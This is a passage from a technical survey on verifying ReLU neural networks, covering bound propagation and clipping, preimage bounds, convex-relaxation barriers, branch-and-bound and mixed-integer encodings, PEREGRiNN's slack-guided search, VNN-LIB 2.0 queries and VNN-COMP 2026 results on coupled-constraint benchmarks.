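| Controllers with Lyapunov conditions (lsnc) | 142.3 million boxes, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million boxes, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| Networks for computer systems (nn4sys) | 4.4 million boxes, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

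On the controllers, complete clipping reduced the number of boxes by 96 percent but the running time by only 27 percent, because each remaining box took about 20 times as long. On nn4sys it made the tool 80 percent slower. Across these benchmarks, clipping proved only one more property than the original tool, an ACAS Xu property that the original tool could not finish in time and complete clipping proved in 7 seconds.

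The benefit was larger on harder control problems. For a flying robot that moves in a vertical plane, the task was to prove that a Lyapunov function decreases and that the robot stays within the permitted region. Without clipping, the tool did not finish in three days. Relaxed clipping took 58 hours, and complete clipping took 22. In a version with a larger region, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours. Both checks covered only a thin shell of states, where the Lyapunov function is between 0.2 and 0.20001 in the first and between 2.0 and 2.1 in the second, so the results do not show that the tool could check the whole region in similar time.

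A general linear programming solver could replace complete clipping, but Zhou and colleagues found it far too slow. On one ACAS Xu problem, a leading solver limited to ten iterations took 2.47 seconds per round and produced only slightly more accurate bounds than complete clipping, which took 0.0028 seconds. A solver designed for graphics processors, also limited to ten iterations, returned no valid bound in 48 percent of cases.

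### Multipliers for output and coupled constraints

A multiplier can also carry a constraint on the output back to the input. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) uses this to enclose a preimage, the set of all inputs that produce outputs in a given set. If the given set consists of the unsafe outputs, the preimage is the set of counterexamples.

Their method, INVPROP, encloses the preimage in half-spaces. For a chosen direction c, it looks for a lower bound on c·x over all inputs in the preimage. Suppose the unsafe outputs satisfy H·N(x) + d ≤ 0. For any multiplier γ ≥ 0, the term γ(H·N(x) + d) is then zero or negative at every counterexample, so adding it to c·x cannot increase the value there. The minimum of

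c·x + γ(H·N(x) + d)

over the whole input set is therefore a valid lower bound. This minimum is still hard to compute exactly, so INVPROP bounds it with the same lines as ordinary bound propagation and adjusts γ and the slopes α to improve the result. Setting γ to zero gives ordinary bound propagation.

Kotha and colleagues point out that this expression is a linear function of the output of a network with a direct connection from the input to the last layer. Adding a linear coupled constraint requires no new method, because the expression already combines x and N(x), and the constraint's a·x term only changes the weights on the direct connection.

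In the controller example, a next state of 1 or more means 1 − 1.5x + N(x) ≤ 0. To find the smallest x for which this can happen, we minimise

x + γ(1 − 1.5x + N(x)) ≥ x + γ(0.75 − 0.25x),

where the inequality uses N(x) ≥ 1.25x − 0.25. Over [−1, 1], the right side has a minimum of −1 for γ = 0, 1 for γ = 2 and 3 for γ = 4. With γ = 4, we therefore get x ≥ 3, as before. The bound grows without limit as γ increases, which is how the multiplier method shows that no solution exists.

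An output constraint can also narrow the ranges of the hidden neurons, since only inputs that lead to a violation matter. Suppose we want all inputs for which the controller's output is at most −0.4. The bound N(x) ≥ 0.25x − 0.25 shows they satisfy x ≤ −0.6. Both phases are fixed for these inputs, so a second pass can use N(x) = 0.5x and finds x ≤ −0.8, which is exact. In ordinary bound propagation, a neuron's bounds depend only on earlier layers, so one pass is enough. With an output constraint, they also depend on later layers, and each improvement can lead to others, so INVPROP repeats the process.

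This works especially well for finding the states from which a system will hit an obstacle. In a test with a controlled point mass, an earlier tool took 43 seconds to compute an enclosure for ten steps ahead, and its volume was 4,021 times that of the true set. INVPROP took 18 seconds, and its enclosure had 1.46 times the true volume. Both volumes are estimates from a million random samples. The gains for image classifiers were much smaller. Adding INVPROP to α,β-CROWN increased the number of robustness problems proved from 149 to 154 out of 200 for digit classifiers, and from 48 to 54 out of 116 difficult cases for an object detector with 167,000 neurons. This is probably because robustness problems start from a small input set, which already gives useful bounds, whereas the obstacle problem starts from the whole state space.

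The computation needed to tighten the bounds on every layer grows with the square of the network's depth, so Kotha and colleagues applied the output constraint only to the last two hidden layers of the object detector.

### The single-neuron barrier

All these methods share a limit that better slopes or multipliers cannot remove. The triangle is the smallest convex set containing the graph of one ReLU over a given input range, so a method that relaxes each neuron separately cannot improve on it without finding tighter ranges. Researchers call this the single-neuron convex barrier. The triangle loses information because it ignores how the inputs of different neurons depend on each other.

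Singh, Ganvir and colleagues illustrated this in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (2019) with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between −1 and 1. The hidden neurons have weighted sums z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and outputs h₁ and h₂. The goal is to prove that the network's output, h₁ + 2h₂, never exceeds 4. Each weighted sum ranges from −2 to 2, so the triangles give h₁ ≤ 0.5z₁ + 1 and h₂ ≤ 0.5z₂ + 1. The network's output is then at most 3 + 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which reaches 5 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. At that point z₁ is 0, so the first neuron outputs 0, but its triangle allows 1.

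The triangles do not record that z₁ and z₂ cannot both be large. Their absolute values add up to at most 2. Since |z| = 2·ReLU(z) − z, we can write this fact as a linear inequality:

2h₁ + 2h₂ − z₁ − z₂ ≤ 2.

The sum z₁ + z₂ equals 2x₁, so h₁ + h₂ is at most 1 + x₁, which is at most 2. Adding h₂ ≤ 2 gives h₁ + 2h₂ ≤ 4, which proves the property.

The same idea proves the controller requirement N(x) ≥ 0.75x, which the triangles could not prove. The two neurons always satisfy a₁ − a₂ = x, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. Substituting a₁ − a₂ for x turns N(x) − 0.75x into 0.25a₁ + 0.25a₂, which cannot be negative.

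Singh and colleagues developed this into k-ReLU, which relaxes groups of k neurons together. For a digit classifier with nine layers of 200 neurons, they computed a box around all outputs and measured its volume. Treating neurons in pairs made the volume about 9 million times smaller than treating them separately, and groups of three made it 1.5 billion times smaller. Spread evenly over the ten outputs, these reductions correspond to ranges about 5 and 8 times narrower. The optimal relaxation of a group combines up to 2ᵏ cases, one for each combination of phases, so computing it exactly is practical only for small groups.

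### Why larger groups are not enough

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that even an arbitrarily large group does not always give exact bounds. They study the tightest possible relaxation of a whole layer, with no limit on computing time. The hardness results from earlier sections do not rule out exact bounds in this setting, because they apply only to polynomial-time methods.

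Their counterexample has two inputs between −1 and 1. The first hidden layer outputs

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The possible pairs (u₁, u₂) form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two thin spikes along the axes that extend to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose smallest value over these pairs is 1. But any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the final output would be 0. Constraints on later layers cannot exclude this point because they do not involve the original inputs. The best lower bound is therefore at most 0, and multiplying the output weights by 1,000 makes the error 1,000 times larger.

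Relaxing several layers together does not solve the problem either. For any fixed fraction of the layers below 100 percent, Mao and colleagues construct a network on which relaxing that fraction at a time gives inexact bounds. They do this by inserting extra layers that pass their values on unchanged, until no constraint can link the two parts of the network. They call this limit the universal convex barrier and show that it also applies to networks with tanh or sigmoid activations. This does not mean that such methods fail on most networks, and the triangles were exact for the controller's next state.

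They describe two ways to make the layer-by-layer relaxation exact again. One is to rewrite the network. For every ReLU network and input polytope, there is another network that computes the same outputs and that the relaxation bounds exactly. Their construction widens the hidden layers with neurons that copy the input forward, much like the copies used for coupled constraints. The rest of the network has to change too, because in the counterexample, copies alone would still allow the point (1, 1), and the later layers would still map it to 0.

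The existence of such a network does not provide a practical method. If we already knew that the smallest output was m, we could replace N(x) with m + ReLU(N(x) − m), which gives the same outputs on the input set. The lower bound would then be exactly m, even with the triangle relaxation, but we would have to know m to build this network.

The other way is to cut the input set into polytopes. If every layer's weighted sums form a convex set on each piece, the layer-by-layer relaxation is exact there. In the counterexample, we can cut the input set where u₁ or u₂ becomes zero. This gives four pieces, whose images in the first layer are the triangle, the two axis segments and the point (0, 0). None of these images contains (1, 1), and the bound becomes exactly 1. This takes fewer pieces than the six combinations of phases that the network has on this input set, not counting boundaries.

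Mao and colleagues prove that multi-neuron relaxations never need more pieces than there are combinations of phases. They also state that single-neuron relaxations never need fewer, for any network and input set. Taken literally, the second statement is false for the controller. Its neurons change phase at zero, yet the triangles give its exact output range, [−0.5, 1], without any cut.

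## Searching over neuron phases for an exact answer

When a relaxation is inconclusive, a complete solver starts to fix neuron phases. Consider the network

N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1,

whose output must never exceed 0.6. The output is 0 for negative x, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and stays there, so the requirement holds. Let a₁ and a₂ be the outputs of the two hidden neurons. The triangle relaxation allows a₁ to be as large as 0.5 + 0.5x, while a₂ must be at least 0 and at least x − 0.5. The largest value of a₁ − a₂ is then 0.75, at x = 0.5, where the triangle allows a₁ = 0.75 but the real neuron outputs 0.5. This bound is above 0.6, so it proves nothing.

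Fixing the phase of the first neuron is enough to prove the requirement, without fixing the phase of the second. If the first neuron is inactive, a₁ is 0 and the network's output is at most 0. If it is active, a₁ is x, and x − a₂ is at most 0.5 because a₂ is at least x − 0.5. Every input belongs to one of these two cases, so the requirement holds.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound repeats this step for as long as necessary:

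1. Relax every neuron whose phase is still open, and look for a violation of the requirement.
2. If the relaxed problem has no solution, close the case.
3. If it has one, run the real network on the input found. If the violation is real, stop and report it.
4. Otherwise choose an open neuron, make one case in which it is active and one in which it is inactive, and return to step 1 for both.

The property holds once every case is closed. The method is complete because the linear program is exact when no open neurons remain. With s open neurons, the search may have to solve up to 2ˢ⁺¹ − 1 linear programs, which is 2,047 for ten neurons. Solving one for each of the 2ˢ combinations of phases directly takes only 1,024. Branch and bound is faster only if it closes cases early, since each closed case rules out all combinations of the phases still open in it. The example above takes three linear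 programs out of a possible seven.

Whether a split helps depends on which neuron the solver chooses and whether it then updates the other neurons' ranges. Suppose the solver had split on the second neuron instead. The inactive case covers inputs up to 0.5 and the active case covers inputs from 0.5 upwards, so both include x = 0.5. The old triangle still allows a₁ = 0.75 there, so neither case closes. If the solver recomputes the first neuron's range in each case, both cases close. For inputs from −1 to 0.5, the new triangle limits a₁ to at most 0.5, and for inputs from 0.5 to 1, the first neuron is always active.

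A coupled constraint adds one condition to the relaxed problem, and that condition applies in every case. For example, the triangles alone could not prove the controller requirement N(x) ≥ 0.75x. Splitting on the first neuron separates positive from negative inputs, and updating the ranges then fixes the second neuron's phase too, so both cases are exact and the proof succeeds. If the coupled constraint is curved but convex, each case is a convex program instead of a linear one, and the loop stays the same. In step 3, the solver has to test the constraint on x and the real N(x), since the relaxed output may differ from N(x).

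### Choosing where to split

Wu and colleagues choose neurons by a measure they call polarity. For a neuron whose weighted sum ranges from l to u, it is

(l + u)/(u − l).

Polarity is 0 if a neuron's range is symmetric around zero, and close to 1 or −1 if the range lies almost entirely on one side. Splitting on such a one-sided neuron usually gives one easy case and one almost as hard as the original problem. In the example, the first neuron has the range [−1, 1] and polarity 0, and the second has [−1.5, 0.5] and polarity −0.5. Choosing the polarity closest to 0 selects the first neuron, which is the better one to split here.

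Balanced cases matter most when several processors share the search. Wu and colleagues compare a split into cases that take 10 and 300 seconds with one into cases that take 150 and 160 seconds. Both splits take 310 seconds in total, but two processors finish the first in 300 seconds and the second in 160.

Wu and colleagues' parallel algorithm, Split-and-Conquer, gives each case a time limit. If a case exceeds it, the algorithm splits the case further and gives the new cases more time. The work on a case that times out is wasted, but they prove that when the property holds, fewer than a quarter of the solver calls time out if the algorithm starts with at least four cases and always splits into four.

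Splitting the input set instead of the phases works well for networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu. In an image classifier with hundreds of inputs, halving the range of one pixel fixes few phases, so Wu and colleagues split on neurons for such networks.

### The mixed-integer encoding

A mixed-integer program can describe the whole network exactly, so that a general-purpose solver does the branching. Each neuron with an open phase gets a variable d that must be 0 or 1. For a weighted sum z between l and u, the output h satisfies

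h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·d, h ≤ z − l·(1 − d).

With d = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force h to equal z, which is the active phase. With d = 0, the first and third force h to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The query's conditions on the input and output complete the program. A linear coupled constraint adds one row, because x and N(x) are both variables. A curved convex constraint needs a solver for mixed-integer convex programs.

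The solver starts by allowing d to take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating d from the four inequalities then gives exactly the triangle relaxation. In the example, the solver finds the point with x = 0.5 and a₁ = 0.75, where the first neuron's d has to be 0.75. Because this is not a whole number, the solver branches on it and considers the same two cases as before. The second neuron's d can be 0 or 1 at the same point, so that neuron needs no branching.

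The encoding depends on l and u, so a tool needs bounds on every neuron before it can write the program. In *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, a master's thesis on the tool PEREGRiNN, Khedr (2021) names interval arithmetic and linear programming as two ways to compute them. Bounds that are too wide slow the search, though the encoding stays exact. If the tool used −10 and 10 for the first neuron, the first bound on the output would be 5.25 instead of 0.75. Bounds that are too narrow are worse because they make the solver unsound. An upper bound of 0.5 on the same neuron would remove all inputs above 0.5 from the search, so the solver would miss any violations there.

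### Reluplex-style solvers

Reluplex starts from the same variables but ignores the ReLUs at first. It treats each neuron's weighted sum and output as independent and uses the simplex method to satisfy the linear constraints. It then finds the neurons whose output doesn't match their weighted sum under the ReLU and tries to repair them one at a time by changing either value. Many ReLUs may not matter for the query, and the solver never has to split on those.

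In the example, a violation requires a₁ − a₂ ≥ 0.6 (ignoring the difference between "above" and "at or above"). One possible run starts at x = 0 with a₁ = 0.6 and a₂ = 0. The first neuron should output 0 at x = 0, not 0.6, and the solver can repair this by raising x to 0.6. The second neuron's weighted sum is now 0.1, so a₂ has to rise to 0.1. This forces a₁ up to 0.7, which makes the first neuron wrong again. Each round raises x by 0.1 until x reaches its upper limit of 1.

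No violation exists, so more repairs cannot find one. The solver instead splits on a neuron's phase after repairing that neuron a fixed number of times. Wu and colleagues report that the original Reluplex allowed 20 repairs and that splitting earlier is sometimes faster. If the first neuron is inactive, a₁ is 0 and a violation is impossible. If it is active, x = 0.6 and a₂ = 0 still satisfy the linear constraints, so the solver also splits on the second neuron, and neither case allows a violation.

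A linear coupled constraint is again one more inequality, and it can also involve hidden neurons. Wu and colleagues exclude every nonlinear constraint other than ReLU, so a user has to replace a curved constraint with straight lines, as in the stopping-distance example.

Neither encoding is always faster. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* compared an extension of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, with the mixed-integer tool MIPVerify and found their strengths complementary.

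### PEREGRiNN's relaxed program

PEREGRiNN also splits on neuron phases, but it uses the result of each convex program to decide which neuron to split next. Khedr and colleagues keep only two sides of the triangle:

a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z,

where z is a neuron's weighted sum and a its output in the relaxed program. Without the top side, the program needs no bounds l and u, but the relaxation is much weaker because a can be arbitrarily large. Once the search fixes a neuron, PEREGRiNN replaces these inequalities with the exact linear conditions for its phase. The conditions on the input and output, including the coupled constraints h(x, N(x)) ≤ 0, go into the program directly.

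If the program has no solution, that case needs no further search. Otherwise, PEREGRiNN looks for the solution with the smallest total slack, where a neuron's slack is a − z. This is meant to get as close as possible to a real run of the network. Minimising a sum of non-negative terms also tends to make many of them exactly zero, which leaves fewer neurons to split on.

In the first example, a violation again requires a₁ − a₂ ≥ 0.6. The smallest total slack is 0.1, all of it on the first neuron. Splitting on that neuron rules out a violation in both cases, so choosing the neuron with the most slack works here.

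The controller example shows how this works with a coupled constraint. The next state is

x' = 1.5x − a₁ + 0.5a₂,

and the two slacks are a₁ − x and a₂ + x, so their total is a₁ + a₂. To leave the safe interval at the top, the next state has to be at least 1 + δ for some positive δ. This means that

a₂ ≥ 2 + 2δ − 3x + 2a₁.

The smallest total is 2 + 2δ, which the program attains for any x between 0 and 1 with a₁ = x and a₂ = 2 + 2δ − x. All the slack is then in the second neuron.

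Splitting on the second neuron resolves this query. If the neuron is active, x is at most 0, a₂ is −x, and the next state is x − a₁, which cannot be positive. If it is inactive, x is at least 0, a₂ is 0, and the next state is at most 0.5x, which is at most 0.5.

To leave at the bottom, the next state must be at most −1 − δ. The smallest total slack is then 1 + δ, for any x between −1 and 0, and all of it is on the first neuron. If this neuron is active, the next state is 0.5x + 0.5a₂, which is never negative. If it is inactive, the next state is at least x, and so at least −1. Neither case allows a next state as low as −1 − δ, so both are closed.

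| Query | Smallest total slack | Neuron with the slack | Linear programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| x' ≥ 1 + δ | 2 + 2δ | second | 3 |
| x' ≤ −1 − δ | 1 + δ | first | 3 |

The proof takes six linear programs. The full triangle relaxation proves the same requirement with two linear programs and no splits, and checking both linear regions directly takes four. On a network this small, the weaker relaxation adds more linear programs than the guidance removes.

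The slack also doesn't reliably distinguish real solutions from false ones, because it can be positive even when a neuron's output is correct. An inactive neuron with z = −0.8 correctly outputs 0, but its slack is 0.8. Suppose the query is whether the controller can output −0.4 or less. The real counterexample x = −0.8 has a₁ = 0, a₂ = 0.8 and a total slack of 0.8. The false solution x = 0 with the same a₁ and a₂ has the same total slack, so both receive the same penalty. Measuring the distance to the nearer of the two phases, which is the smaller of a and a − z, would separate them, but that function isn't convex, so a convex solver could not minimise it.

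For this reason, PEREGRiNN splits only on neurons whose output is wrong in the solution. Among these, it considers only those in the layer closest to the input and picks the one with the most slack.

### Layer weights and sampling

PEREGRiNN starts with the early layers because it also uses symbolic intervals, which describe neurons by linear formulas in the input. Once every neuron in the earlier layers has a fixed phase, these formulas are exact for the next layer. The symbolic intervals can then fix more phases or settle a case without solving another linear program.

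This order works best if the slack is also in the early layers, so Khedr and colleagues multiply each layer's slack by a weight. To see the effect, take a network with one neuron in each of two hidden layers, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(a − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1. The query is whether b can reach 0.6. (It cannot exceed 0.5, and interval arithmetic alone would prove this.) The total slack is

(a − x) + (b − a + 0.5) = b − x + 0.5,

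which is at least 0.1. The variable a cancels, so the solver can divide this slack between the two neurons in any way. If the second layer's slack counts ten times as much as the first's, the cheapest solution is a = 1.1, which puts all the slack on the first neuron. With the weights reversed, it is a = 1, and the second neuron gets all the slack.

The weights must therefore increase from the input towards the output. In the first version of the paper, from June 2020, Khedr and colleagues stated the same aim but gave the largest weight to the first layer, which has the opposite effect. They also used a different rule within each layer in that version, splitting first on the neuron phase that covers the smallest volume of inputs.

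Weights large enough to guarantee the effect can make the solver numerically unstable. The implementation instead multiplies the weight by 1,000 from one layer to the next, which doesn't guarantee the effect. Even so, the last of six hidden layers has 10¹⁵ times the weight of the first, a ratio close to the limit of ordinary floating-point precision.

Before the search, PEREGRiNN draws random points from the input polytope and runs the real network on them. If it finds a violation, it stops without searching. For the controller with Q = [−0.4, 1], a tenth of the inputs are counterexamples, so 50 random points find one with more than 99 percent probability. Sampling is much less useful when the counterexamples fill only a tiny part of the input set.

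### Robustness experiments

Khedr and colleagues tested PEREGRiNN on 300 robustness queries in 2021. They used 50 images, maximum pixel changes of 0.02 and 0.05, and three digit classifiers trained on MNIST. The networks had 512, 1,024 and 1,536 ReLUs. The preprint's table lists too many layers for the two larger networks, but Khedr gives two, four and six hidden layers of 256 neurons each, which matches the ReLU counts.

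Each tool ran on a single processor core. "Decided" in the table includes both proofs and counterexamples.

| Tool | Main approach | Queries decided | More decided by PEREGRiNN | Average speed-up of PEREGRiNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEREGRiNN | slack-guided splitting | 206 | | |
| nnenum | layer-by-layer reachability | 172 | 20% | 1.25× |
| Venus | mixed-integer programming | 159 | 30% | 1.35× |
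| Neurify | convex relaxation and neuron splitting | 149 | about 40% | 1.4× |
| Marabou | modified simplex method | 125 | 65% | 1.85× |

These margins later shrank. PEREGRiNN's count fell to 190, which is 10 to 51 percent higher than the other tools' counts, and its average speed-up fell to between 1.15 and 1.65.

The average also doesn't show how the tools differed on easy and hard queries. Neurify decided far more queries than any other tool under very short time limits, often in about a hundredth of a second, but never decided more than 149. PEREGRiNN was slower on easy queries but kept deciding more as the time limit rose. The preprint gives the limit as 300 seconds, but its raw results include answers after 534 and 557 seconds and timeouts at 600, so the real limit was probably 600.

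In the raw results, PEREGRiNN decided only 6 of the 50 queries on the largest network with pixel changes of up to 0.05. Five of the answers were counterexamples, and one was a proof of robustness.

Khedr and colleagues removed parts of the method to measure what each one contributed. They left out the two larger networks at the larger pixel change, leaving 200 queries. With time limits above about 1.2 seconds, the tool decided the most queries when it used the weighted penalty. The unweighted penalty came second, considerably ahead of a program that only checks whether a solution exists. Reversing the layer weights made the tool slower. With the full method, nearly 130 of the queries needed fewer than 25 convex programs.

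The rule for choosing a neuron within a layer mattered less. Splitting on the neuron with the most slack did better than splitting on the one with the least or on a random one. But in a later count over all queries, it required only 178 fewer convex programs than the least-slack rule and 686 fewer than random choice. Most of the benefit seems to come from the penalty.

### A test with coupled constraints

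None of the robustness queries contains a coupled constraint, but Khedr describes a second test that does. A network steers a flying robot past obstacles, using distances measured by a laser scanner. The room is divided into regions in which these distances are an affine function Hx + d of the robot's position x. The next position is

Ax + B·N(Hx + d),

where A and B describe the robot's motion. For each region and each obstacle, the query is whether the robot can move from the region into the obstacle in one step. This is a coupled constraint on x and the network's output.

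Khedr applied the method to ten networks with the same architecture and the same amount of training. At the finest division of the room, which had 98 regions, the number of safe regions ranged from 33 to 74 across the networks.

The running times for a single pair of regions varied enormously:

| Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 69 seconds |
| 2 | 512 | 20 seconds |
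| 3 | 256 | 1.9 hours |
| 5 | 256 | 4.4 seconds |
| 6 | 512 | 9.9 hours |

The network with 100,000 neurons was easy, probably because the position has only two coordinates and each region is small, so few neurons can change phase within a region. Depth usually made the queries harder, but five layers of 256 neurons took far less time than three. With only one time per architecture, we can't separate the effect of size from that of the particular weights.

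Khedr also reports that PEREGRiNN handled networks 100 times larger than those handled by an earlier solver, SMC, and ran 1,900 times faster. The figures for SMC come from an earlier publication, so the two solvers were not compared directly on the same queries.

In the 2020 version of the paper, Khedr and colleagues claim that no other verifier supported coupled constraints. This is overstated for linear constraints, which Reluplex and the mixed-integer encodings can include as extra rows. Supporting nonlinear convex constraints is a real extension, but the robot test does not cover it because the robot's constraints are linear.

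### Replacing the linear programs

PEREGRiNN solves a convex program for almost every case, which becomes slow when a search creates millions of cases. Bound propagation is much faster, and verifiers such as α,β-CROWN use it inside branch and bound.

For the first example, it gives

N(x) ≤ 0.5 + 0.5x − α(x − 0.5),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. With α = 0.5, the right side is 0.75 for every x, the same bound as the linear program found. After the split, the active case gives N(x) ≤ x − α(x − 0.5), which is 0.5 for α = 1. The inactive case gives N(x) ≤ −α(x − 0.5), which is 0 for α = 0. Choosing α well therefore proves the requirement without a linear program.

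The verifier must also use the condition that each fixed phase places on the input. Suppose the first neuron is active and the second inactive. The output is then x, whose maximum over the whole input box is 1. The second neuron's phase requires x − 0.5 ≤ 0, and a multiplier β ≥ 0 adds this condition to the bound:

N(x) ≤ x − β(x − 0.5).

With β = 1, the bound is 0.5 for every x. Fixing every phase would not guarantee an exact answer without such multipliers or some other way to use these conditions. A linear coupled constraint can be added to the bound with its own multiplier, as in INVPROP.

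Bound propagation also extends to much larger networks. Kotha and colleagues tested it on an object detector with about 100 times as many neurons as PEREGRiNN's largest digit classifier, although the verifier left more than half of the difficult queries unproved.

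## Choosing a tool and checking its verdict

Most current verifiers read a network file in ONNX, a common format for trained networks, and a query file in VNN-LIB, a text format for constraints. A VNN-LIB query describes a violation of the property, so "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds.

### Writing the query

VNN-LIB 1.0 assumes one network with inputs X_0, X_1, … and outputs Y_0, Y_1, …, and a query is a list of conditions on these variables. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 has no formal grammar, so developers have written parsers that accept different variants. This makes it hard to say whether version 1.0 allows coupled constraints. Roy and colleagues list the same arithmetic operations for both versions, but Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP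 2026)* that version 1.0 could not express linear arithmetic constraints. It is safest to assume that a tool reading version 1.0 accepts only limits on single variables and comparisons between outputs.

Version 2.0 settles the question. The user can add, subtract and multiply any inputs and outputs, compare the results, and join the comparisons with "and" and "or". After a line with the version number, the controller requirement takes one query:

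```
(declare-network controller
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (or (> (- (* 1.5 X[0]) Y[0]) 1.0)
            (< (- (* 1.5 X[0]) Y[0]) -1.0)))
```

The last condition covers both ways the next state could leave [−1, 1], each of which involves both the input and the output. The next state never leaves this interval, so the correct answer is "unsatisfiable".

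Products allow curved constraints, such as the stopping distance v²/10 from the earlier example. The grammar has no division, exponentials or sines, and a solver may still reject a constraint that the format allows.

A query can also declare several networks. If the user marks a second network as equal to the first, the query has the two copies needed to check monotonicity or global robustness, and the solver can reuse bounds from one copy in the other. The user can also mark two networks as isomorphic, with the same structure but different weights, to compare a network before and after retraining.

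### What current tools accept

Ladner and colleagues ranked 13 tools in July 2026. α,β-CROWN came first, with 2,344 of 2,400 points on the 24 main benchmarks and all 600 on six additional ones. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 and 574, and PyRAT third with 1,814 and 478. Vibecheck is new, and its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

All the ranked tools in the table below accept an "or" on the outputs, because the competition expresses robustness as "some other class scores at least as high". The rules also allow an "or" on the inputs, which covers unions of boxes. The evidence is less direct for other input sets and for mixed inequalities. Four benchmarks exist only in version 2.0, and the organisers have not yet published descriptions of them. Two compare ACAS Xu networks or copies of one, which normally requires conditions that link the inputs of both.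 A third concerns adaptive cruise control and has a single network, so it presumably uses arithmetic on inputs and outputs that version 1.0 lacked.

| Tool | "Or" on outputs | Input sets other than boxes | Inequalities mixing inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | yes | linked inputs of two networks | probably |
| Vibecheck | yes | linked inputs of two networks | probably |
| PyRAT | yes | relations between inputs | probably |
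| NeuralSAT | yes | not documented | not documented |
| NNV | yes | linked inputs of two networks | probably |
| CORA | yes | linked inputs of two networks | not documented |
| nnenum | yes | not documented | not documented |
| Marabou | one query per alternative | any linear inequality | any linear inequality |

"Not documented" means that the answer is in neither the team's description in the competition report nor its results, so the user should try a tiny query with a known answer, such as the controller's. PyRAT's team says most explicitly that its tool now handles relations between inputs and between networks. Marabou is in neither the 2025 nor the 2026 ranking, so its row is based on its method, which works on one list of linear constraints over all the network's variables.

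Cost and licences may also matter. α,β-CROWN needs Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, for certain benchmarks. NNV and CORA need MATLAB, and PyRAT is closed source but free for academic research. The teams in the ranking choose their own tools' settings, so a new user may get worse results than they did.

Users can often start with a simple tool. SuperSimple, which Ladner and colleagues include as a baseline, searches for a counterexample with a gradient-based attack and then tries bound propagation without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples on the main benchmarks, 85 percent as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27 percent as many. A user who suspects that a property fails may therefore not need a complete solver.

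### When a tool lacks coupling

If a tool cannot read a mixed inequality, the user can build the combined expression into the network, either by copying the inputs forward as described earlier or with a skip connection, which carries the input directly to a later layer. The LinearizeNN benchmark does this. It contains an image-based controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, together with simpler linear models that approximate the controller in different regions. For each region, the requirement is

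Ax + b + L ≤ N(x) ≤ Ax + b + U,

where L and U are the permitted errors. The proposers added a skip connection and one linear layer, so that the tools see only ordinary limits on outputs. Some tools support skip connections poorly or not at all, in which case copying neurons is the safer choice.

The same method lets a tool that accepts only boxes handle an input polytope. In the earlier example, two sensor readings between 0 and 1 never differ by more than 0.1. The user can keep the unit square as the input box, add the difference of the readings as an extra output, and define a violation as a bad output with a difference between −0.1 and 0.1. These conditions are all joined by "and", so they add no queries.

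Expressions outside the grammar of version 2.0 must still be built into the network. The ml4acopf benchmark, for example, checks a network that predicts how to run a power grid. One requirement is that the power balances at each point of the grid, which involves the demand (the input), the predicted settings (the output), and sines and cosines of the voltage angles. The benchmark therefore uses additional layers to compute the size of each violation, and only tools that support such functions can handle these layers.

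Some benchmarks avoid coupling by weakening or tightening the requirement. In cGAN, one network generates a picture of a car at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The two distances should agree, but the query limits the request to a small range and requires the estimate to fall in a slightly wider range with the same centre. This is a separate-set check on a small piece of the input set. For example, if the request lies between 10.0 and 10.2 and the estimate may lie between 9.9 and 10.3, a request of 10.0 with an estimate of 10.3 passes, so the check tolerates an error of 0.3 although the output range is only 0.1 wider on each side.

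Changing the network can introduce mistakes, because the solver then checks a different file from the one in use. Running both files on a few thousand random inputs and comparing the combined output with the expression computed from the original network can catch them. Suppose the controller's user copies the input as 1.5·ReLU(x + 1) but forgets to subtract 1.5. At x = 0.8, the new network then outputs 1.9 instead of 0.4, so a single test input reveals the mistake.

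### Results on coupled benchmarks

The table shows how many instances each tool solved on benchmarks that involve coupling. A dash means the tool solved none or did not enter.

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | NNV | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Safety certificates (cersyve) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
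| Lyapunov conditions (lsnc_relu) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | – | 9 | – |
| Power grid (ml4acopf) | 69 | 68 | 66 | 40 | 48 | 19 | – |
| Two ACAS Xu networks compared | 50 | 50 | 38 | 40 | – | – | – |
| Monotonicity of ACAS Xu | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | – | 50 | – |
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 50 | 49 | 49 | – | 19 | – |

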